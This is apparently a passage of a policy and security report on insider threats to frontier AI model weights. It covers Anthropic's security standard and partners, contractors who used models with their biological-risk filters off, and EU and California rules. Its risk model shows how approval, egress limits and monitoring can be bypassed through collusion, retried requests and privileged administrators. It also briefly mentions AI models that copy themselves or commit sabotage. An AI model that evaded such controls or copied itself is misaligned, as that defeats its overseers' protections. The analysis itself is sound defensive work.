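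An Anthropic employee replied that this was not the intended meaning. He had understood sophisticated insiders to be people with authorized access to the weights, and did not know why the policy was worded differently. He doubted that thousands of people at the partners had such authorization. He read the standard as covering a technician who has physical access to the machine but no permission to see the weights, and he believed Anthropic was well protected against such a person. He said he did not know all the details of how the company had checked its partners' controls.

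His reading makes the promise more useful but much harder to keep. Another participant defended it by pointing to Amazon's Nitro System, which uses special chips and software to give Amazon's staff no way to log in to a customer's machine. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps in that claim. The critic answered that this does not settle what someone with physical possession of the hardware could do. He noted that Anthropic itself had published a paper on what data centres would need to withstand physical attacks, and took the paper as a sign that they did not yet have those protections.

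The critic seems right about the wording, and Anthropic used almost the same words again in February 2026. The technical question is less settled. Nitro is good evidence that an ordinary Amazon administrator cannot copy the weights remotely, but it is not evidence about Google's or Microsoft's machines. Cheap attacks on the memory of protected processors, like the one researchers published in October 2025, suggest that a skilled team with physical access to the machine is a real threat. Such a team would also need time, privacy and probably a superior's help, and a large cloud company that stole a customer's model would risk most of its business.

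Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including code review by several people, separation between customers, protection against insiders and approval before anyone gets access to a deployed model. Outsiders can't check whether the partners comply, because the contracts are private, as are the names and number of partner staff with any kind of access. Anthropic could resolve the argument about wording by stating in one sentence of its policy whether a partner's technician counts as a sophisticated insider.

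The best-documented failure at a partner so far involved contractors with a much less technical job. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. They used models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview. That model was available to them for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

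Nobody took any weights, so the incident does not show that ASL-3's controls on weights failed. But these insiders worked for other companies, and it took a tip to reveal their several weeks of improper access, as it did with Ding at Google.

### What the policy promises now

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, in force since July, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own plans include a promise to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, while protection against fully privileged insiders is among its recommendations for the industry.

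That recommendation applies once AI can replace a company's researchers or dramatically speeds up AI progress. The developer should then be able to argue convincingly that its AI would not make it much easier for even a malicious employee with the highest level of access to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says this covers the most privileged engineers and goes "up to and including the company's CEO". It also recommends security against theft at about RAND's level 4, but says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

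In November 2026, an amended version of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock-market launch, disclosed that the company had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. By Anthropic's own reasoning, the industry now needs protection against the insiders whom Anthropic's standard excludes. Later that month, the company decided to delay a training run, partly to improve the security of its weights, which is consistent with taking this need seriously.

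Anthropic's plan for this threshold relies heavily on monitoring. The company intends to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, a goal it calls "eyes on everything". According to the August risk report, offline monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. Like other monitoring, the planned system would be more useful against sabotage than against a quick theft.

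Outside scrutiny should also increase. The policy requires at least one external reviewer when a risk report covers models past the threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers must have no financial stake in Anthropic. They see nearly everything and publish their criticisms. They can't order the company to change anything, but they could say whether the number of people with access is reasonable without revealing the number.

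The July revision also narrowed access to complete risk reports within Anthropic, partly because the company has grown. Anthropic used to share these reports with all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees and gives the others a version with minimal redactions. This restriction is sensible, but it also means fewer employees can notice when a public claim about security is wrong.

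### Other companies' commitments

Anthropic's exclusion stands out partly because it is explicit. Other leading developers have usually said less about which employees their security is meant to stop. OpenAI described its controls in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework set out when each company will tighten security.

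| Company | What it has said | What this means for insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Highly protected against most attackers, with named exclusions | Excludes anyone who can request access to systems that process weights |
| OpenAI | Access to stored weights needs approval from more than one person and expires | Describes a control, without saying which insiders it should stop |
| Google DeepMind | RAND's level 2 for several dangerous abilities, level 3 or 4 for AI that speeds up or automates AI research | Reaches RAND's insider level only at the research thresholds |
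| Meta | Limits high-risk models to a core research team and critical-risk models to a small number of experts | Limits numbers, but gives no figure |
| xAI | Security sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor" | Does not settle whether an employee counts |

These statements are difficult to rank because they describe different things. OpenAI names a control, Google DeepMind names a security level and Meta describes the size of a group. Google DeepMind's is the easiest to test in principle because outsiders know what RAND's levels involve, but it recommends a level for models with particular abilities and doesn't show that the company has reached it. xAI's phrase is the broadest, since even a disgruntled engineer is a non-state actor. If xAI had secured its models against every such person, it would be ahead of Anthropic, but that seems unlikely given how easily someone changed Grok's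 instructions in 2025.

Anthropic admits more than the other four companies, but that doesn't show it is the least protected. It is easier to criticize because it published a specific exclusion instead of promising only "appropriate" security. If critics punish only the company that is candid, the others will learn to stay vague.

### What the EU and California require

The law now limits how vague a company can be. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that voluntary policies like Anthropic's were a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

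The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the hardware they run on. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives companies a way to show that they comply. A company that signs its safety chapter must define which attackers its security should stop, including insiders. It must also run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights, and on those with access to the systems that control such access. That would cover many infrastructure engineers as well as researchers. The code also asks for training in recognising insider threats, limits on the number of people who can reach weights outside hardened interfaces, and protection against AI models that try to copy themselves or commit sabotage.

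The code has no exemption for insiders who can request access. A signatory might still argue that its goal covers insiders in general and that stopping the most privileged ones is not yet possible, but it would have to persuade the EU's AI Office. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act.

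California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". This covers sabotage as well as theft, and insiders as well as hackers, but the law sets no minimum standard, so a company with weak security could comply by describing it accurately. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers how it protects weights, in December 2025.

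The two systems differ most in what happens after a theft.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty concerning insiders | Name them as a threat, check their backgrounds and limit access | Describe the protections and follow the description |
| Reporting stolen weights | To the AI Office, within five days of learning of a serious breach | To the state's emergency office within 15 days, but only if the theft results in death or injury |
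| Who enforces it | The AI Office | The state attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

If an engineer copied a model and secretly sold it to a foreign company, SB 53 would probably not require the developer to report the theft, because nobody would have been hurt. A signatory of the EU code would have to tell the AI Office, though the public might not find out. The absence of known thefts should become somewhat more reassuring to European officials over time, but only if companies notice thefts when they happen.

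Neither California nor the EU sends inspectors to count the engineers with access. California relies on the company's own description, and its attorney general would normally have no reason to doubt it without a complaint, a leak or an incident. The EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines since August 2026, but it has to choose which companies to examine and needs staff who understand their systems. The Defense Department's inspector general had the right to enter the NSA's machine rooms and the expertise to test the locks, and found that five of seven reforms had fallen short. No public authority has yet published a comparable test of an AI company.

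## How much risk broad access adds: a worked estimate

Without an independent test like the NSA inspector general's, outsiders cannot measure how likely an AI company's engineers are to steal a model. They can still estimate it from the number of people with access and how often people in roughly similar positions have abused their access. This estimate is very uncertain. A foreword to Bengio and colleagues' report describes AI risk management as having "limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps", and both apply to insider theft.

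### The formula

Let $N$ be the number of people who can copy a model's weights without anyone else's help, $a$ the chance that one of them makes a serious attempt in a given year, and $s$ the chance that an attempt succeeds. Each person then has a yearly chance $as$ of stealing the model. If people act independently, the chance that nobody does so is $(1-as)^N$, which is very close to $e^{-Nas}$ when $as$ is small. The yearly chance of at least one theft is therefore about

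$$P = 1 - e^{-Nas}$$

When the result is only a few per cent, halving $N$, $a$ or $s$ roughly halves the risk.

No leading developer publishes $N$, but a developer's headcount limits how many of its own staff $N$ can include. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Anthropic had around 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported in March that OpenAI had 4,500 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. The examples below use $N = 1{,}000$, or about a fifth of Anthropic's staff. That would be high for a company that guards its weights carefully, but it is a much smaller share than at Twitter, where half the workforce could reach live systems.

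$N$ has to include people who never use their access. Facebook once stored users' passwords in readable form, and an insider told Krebs on Security (2019) that more than 20,000 employees could search them. According to logs, about 2,000 engineers or developers had run queries that touched the passwords. Counting only those 2,000 would have missed about nine in ten of the people who could have taken them.

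The examples use 0.5 for $s$, which is a guess. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) reports that three-quarters of the Americans known to have begun spying since 1990 passed on information. That figure excludes spies who were never caught, so the real success rate was probably higher, but a full set of weights is harder to remove than a document. The choice of $s$ matters fairly little, because raising it from 0.5 to 1 can at most double the risk.

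### Two very different rates

The attempt rate $a$ matters far more. Nobody has measured it for model weights, and the available substitutes differ about 2,000-fold.

The low estimate comes from American espionage cases. Herbig's study covers 209 people who committed espionage-related offences between 1947 and 2015, or about three a year. A little over 4 million people held US security clearances in 2015, and the number was often lower before then. Assuming an average of 3 million clearance holders, the rate is about one offender per million a year.

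Some of the 209 had no clearance, so dividing all of them by the cleared population overstates the rate. But the count also leaves out undetected spies, which probably lowers the estimate by more than the uncleared spies raise it. John Walker spied on the US Navy for 20 years before his arrest, and some people who were spying in 2015 may still not have been caught. If investigators find only one spy in ten, the true rate is one in 100,000.

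Even a complete count of spies among people with clearances would be a poor guide to the risk from engineers at an AI company. Most people with a clearance know little that a foreign government would pay for, while anyone who can copy a leading model has access to something that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Rates for the general population are an even worse guide. The Cato Institute (2021) estimated that about one in 2.2 million foreign-born US residents spied and was caught in an average year, but that population includes children, pensioners and millions of people with no access to secrets.

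The high figure comes from Facebook. According to Newshub's *Facebook employees accessed user data to check up on women* (2021), a book by the journalists Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang says that the company fired 52 people for looking at user data for personal reasons between January 2014 and August 2015, and that 16,000 employees had access in 2015. This works out at

$$\frac{52}{16{,}000} \times \frac{12}{20} \approx 0.2\%$$

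a year. Some accounts call all 52 of them engineers, including the headline of Pixel Envy's *In a Period of Eighteen Months, Over Fifty Facebook Engineers Were Fired*, but the passage it quotes from the book says "employees".

The 16,000 figure is also doubtful. Facebook reported only about 12,700 employees at the end of 2015 and 6,300 two years earlier, so the 16,000 may include contractors. With an average of 9,000 people, the rate would be nearly 0.35 per cent. Facebook said it had fired everyone it found misusing data, according to Fox Business' *Facebook reportedly fired 52 employees who were caught spying on users*, so the 52 firings don't include anyone whose misuse went undetected.

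According to MIT Technology Review's *Why Facebook can never fix itself* (2021), these people were mostly men looking up women they were interested in, and the company gave such access to every employee, whatever their job. Looking someone up takes a few seconds and is easy to rationalize as harmless, whereas stealing a model takes planning, probably a buyer, and a willingness to risk prison. The Facebook rate is therefore probably much too high for theft of weights, even though it misses some offenders.

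### What the formula gives

The next table applies both rates, along with an illustrative rate of 1 in 10,000, to a company where 1,000 people can act alone and to one where only 50 can.

| Chance that one person tries in a year | 1,000 people | 50 people | Added by the other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million (known spies) | 0.05% | 0.0025% | 0.05 percentage points |
| 1 in 10,000 (illustrative) | 4.9% | 0.25% | 4.6 percentage points |
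| 0.2% (Facebook dismissals) | 63% | 4.9% | 58 percentage points |

The last column shows the risk that broad access adds, which ranges from negligible to overwhelming.

The rate of 1 in 10,000 is a judgement. The geometric mean of the range's two ends is lower, about 1 in 22,000, which would give 2.2 per cent for 1,000 people. A somewhat higher rate seems reasonable because the low figure misses many spies and is based on people with much less to steal.

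OpenAI's record provides a crude check on the illustrative rate of one case per 10,000 staff-years. The company has probably accumulated roughly 10,000 staff-years since it released ChatGPT in 2022, and prosecutors have accused one employee, Alfozan, of spying on it. But he has pleaded not guilty, the charge does not concern weights, and a single case is compatible with a true rate dozens of times lower or more than five times higher.

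The lack of any confirmed theft of weights rules out little. Suppose staff at the leading developers have had a total of 5,000 person-years of access. If there have been no thefts in $n$ person-years, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate of successful thefts is about $3/n$, which is 0.06 per cent a year in this case. If half of attempts succeed ($s = 0.5$), the limit on attempts is 0.12 per cent, somewhat below the Facebook rate. These limits assume that every theft becomes public. If only one in five does, the limit on attempts rises to 0.6 per cent, and the whole range remains possible.

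Anyone unsure which rate is right should average the resulting probabilities. Giving the spy rate a 25 per cent chance of being right, the illustrative rate 65 per cent and the Facebook rate 10 per cent produces

$$0.25 \times 0.05\% + 0.65 \times 4.9\% + 0.10 \times 63\% \approx 9.5\%$$

Two-thirds of that comes from the Facebook rate, although it is the least likely of the three. An estimate of 2 to 10 per cent a year therefore seems fair for a company where 1,000 people really can take the weights without help. It is not an estimate for Anthropic or OpenAI, whose controls may have made $N$ much smaller. The illustrative 4.9 per cent a year compounds to about 22 per cent over five years.

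### What each control changes

The controls affect different parts of the formula. This table starts from 1,000 people and the illustrative rate. The assumed effect of each control is invented because no company has published measurements.

| Control | What it changes | Chance of theft in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 4.9% |
| Vetting that keeps out one would-be thief in five | $a$ falls by a fifth | 3.9% |
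| Known monitoring that deters half of them | $a$ falls by half | 2.5% |
| An egress limit that leaves time to stop four in five thefts that would have worked | $s$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1 | 1.0% |
| A second person's approval, wrongly given one time in ten | $s$ falls from 0.5 to 0.05 | 0.5% |
| Withdrawing access from 950 people | $N$ falls from 1,000 to 50 | 0.25% |
| Withdrawing access and requiring approval | Both $N$ and $s$ fall | 0.025% |

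Strictly speaking, requiring approval removes people from $N$ because they can no longer act alone, but it is simpler to keep them in and multiply $s$ by the chance that the approver wrongly consents. Confidential computing can remove the people who operate the machines from $N$, but not the people who sign the software.

The 0.025 per cent in the last row is too good to be true, because some of the remaining 50 will administer the approval system itself. If ten of them can bypass it, the expected number of thefts a year is

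$$(40 \times 0.05 + 10 \times 0.5) \times 0.0001 = 0.0007$$

or a chance of about 0.07 per cent. Those ten people account for 71 per cent of it. Once a company has narrowed access and introduced approval, it would gain more by restricting these ten than by improving how approvers review the other 40.

### Where the formula could mislead

Cutting $N$ helps less if a foreign government picks its targets. Herbig found that 40 per cent of the spies since 1990 had been recruits rather than volunteers, and that foreign intelligence services had recruited 60 per cent of those. That makes 24 per cent of all the spies. Suppose the same share of attempts at an AI company comes from foreign recruitment, and a foreign service would find a willing engineer among 50 people as easily as among 1,000. Of the 0.1 attempts expected each year, 0.024 would then remain however few people had access, and the other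 0.076 would shrink in proportion to $N$. With 50 people, the chance of theft would be

$$1 - e^{-(0.024 + 0.076 \times 0.05) \times 0.5} \approx 1.4\%$$

instead of 0.25 per cent. The cut would still reduce the risk by a factor of 3.5, but not by 20. This is close to the worst case, because some of the 50 will be impossible to recruit and the company can watch them all closely.

Approval may also stop fewer thefts than a 10 per cent error rate implies, because a thief whose request is refused can try again with a better excuse. If each approver wrongly consents 10 per cent of the time, a thief who tries three times would have a 27 per cent chance of success, which raises the yearly risk from 0.5 to about 1.4 per cent. The company can prevent most of this increase by investigating refused requests.

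Collusion makes wrongful approval more likely when thieves can choose who approves their requests. If one colleague in a thousand would knowingly help and the thief can find any such person among 50 colleagues, the chance of a wrongful approval rises from 10 to about 14 per cent. Friendship could make willing accomplices more common than this, since family or friends recruited 16 per cent of the spies in Herbig's data from 1990 onwards.

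Multiplying the failure rates of several controls assumes that they fail independently. Suppose approval lets through one attempt in ten and an egress limit one in five, so together they let through 2 per cent. If one misconfigured system or one powerful administrator disables both in 5 per cent of attempts, the combined figure is

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.02 = 6.9\%$$

which is more than three times as high. It is therefore worth having different people run the two controls, even if that is less convenient.

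People's decisions are not independent either. A round of layoffs or a political crisis could make many of them more willing to steal at once. Suppose $a$ is 1 in 1,000 in one year out of ten and zero in the others. Its average is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of at least one theft in a randomly chosen year falls from 4.9 to 3.9 per cent because the thefts cluster in the bad year, when the chance is 39 per cent. A company that can see such a year coming should tighten access before it starts.

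Employees' wealth could make $a$ lower than in other workforces, because an ordinary bribe would not tempt many of them. After Anthropic's stock-market launch, its staff held shares worth an average of about $44 million each (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*). A few very large fortunes raise that average. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million, which puts the typical employee nearer $10 million.

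But money was a motive for only 28 per cent of Herbig's spies since 1990, and 68 per cent received no payment at all. Even if wealth prevented every attempt with a financial motive, $a$ would fall by little more than a quarter. Wealth also doesn't protect against threats to an engineer's family, and contractors and cloud providers' staff generally don't share in it.

### Researchers and other engineers

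Researchers may have more access to weights than other engineers, because they need to examine and modify models. If so, restricting infrastructure and product engineers would leave much of the risk in place. There is no good evidence that either group is more likely to steal. Ding and Alzabarah were infrastructure engineers and the ByteDance intern did research, but nobody can calculate rates from these cases without knowing how many people in each job had similar access.

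We therefore use the same $a$ for everyone and vary the other two numbers. The table below describes an invented company where 1,000 people have access. Its infrastructure administrators have a higher chance of success because they can alter logs and network limits.

| Group | People with access | $s$ | Expected thefts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 400 | 0.4 | 0.016 |
| Infrastructure administrators | 100 | 0.8 | 0.008 |
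| Other engineers | 500 | 0.4 | 0.020 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 0.044 |

The chance of theft at this company is 4.3 per cent a year. Removing the 500 other engineers' access cuts it to 2.4 per cent. This would probably disrupt little work, since most of them can do their jobs through an interface that hides the weights. The researchers account for two-thirds of the remaining risk. If the company also moves all but 40 researchers to such an interface, the total falls to just under 1 per cent, and the 100 administrators account for 83 per cent of that.

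Focusing only on researchers would therefore miss two groups of non-research engineers. Many may have access they don't need, and removing it is the easiest first step. A smaller number run the systems that everyone else's restrictions depend on, and they are likely to be the largest remaining source of risk after the easy cuts to access.

### Whether narrower access is worth the cost

Narrower access reduces the risk for any value of $a$ but slows engineers down, and whether it is worthwhile depends heavily on $a$. Anthropic's valuation at launch was $1.5 trillion. Suppose a theft would permanently reduce that by 1 per cent, or $15 billion.

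At the illustrative rate, withdrawing access from 950 people would avoid an expected loss of about $690 million a year, or roughly $730,000 per person. Few engineers could lose that much productivity by having to ask for permission. At the spy rate, the saving is only about $7,500 per person, and a few days of delay for a highly paid engineer could cancel that out. Someone confident in the spy rate could reasonably object to strict controls on commercial grounds.

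That calculation leaves out harm to everyone else, such as attacks by whoever obtains the model. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore restrict access less than the public would want.

### Sabotage

Sabotage needs a separate estimate because more people can do it, including many engineers who can't read the weights, and one change can be enough. Suppose 2,000 people could make a harmful change and 80 per cent of attempts would work. At the illustrative rate, the yearly chance of at least one successful act is

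$$1 - e^{-2{,}000 \times 0.0001 \times 0.8} \approx 15\%$$

or about three times the chance of theft.

The attempt rate may well be higher for sabotage than for theft, because a saboteur needs no buyer and can act on a sudden grievance. xAI admitted two unapproved changes to Grok's instructions in 2025. If about 1,000 people worked there, that is a rate of 0.2 per cent a year, the same as the Facebook rate. xAI is a biased example, since it drew attention because something went wrong. But if its rate were typical, a company with 2,000 such people should expect about four unauthorized changes a year. Most would presumably do minor or temporary damage, so a 15 per cent chance of sabotage is not necessarily worse than a 4.9 per cent chance of losing the weights for good.

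Hidden sabotage is more serious, and the time it takes to discover matters as much as how often it happens. If successful acts occur at a rate of $\lambda$ a year and each takes an average of $T$ years to discover, the chance that at least one act is undiscovered at a given moment is about $1 - e^{-\lambda T}$. If $\lambda = 0.16$ and discovery takes four and a half months, as long as the ByteDance tampering allegedly lasted, the chance is about 6 per cent. If discovery takes two years, as it might for a well-hidden backdoor, the chance is 27 per cent. Checking data records and repeating parts of training runs can shorten $T$ even when they don't prevent the sabotage.

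Cutting $N$ is harder here than for theft because most engineers are employed to change code. If the company could remove the ability to make such changes from only half of the 2,000 people, the yearly risk would fall from 15 to 7.7 per cent. Mandatory review that stopped half of the remaining attempts would then lower it to 3.9 per cent.
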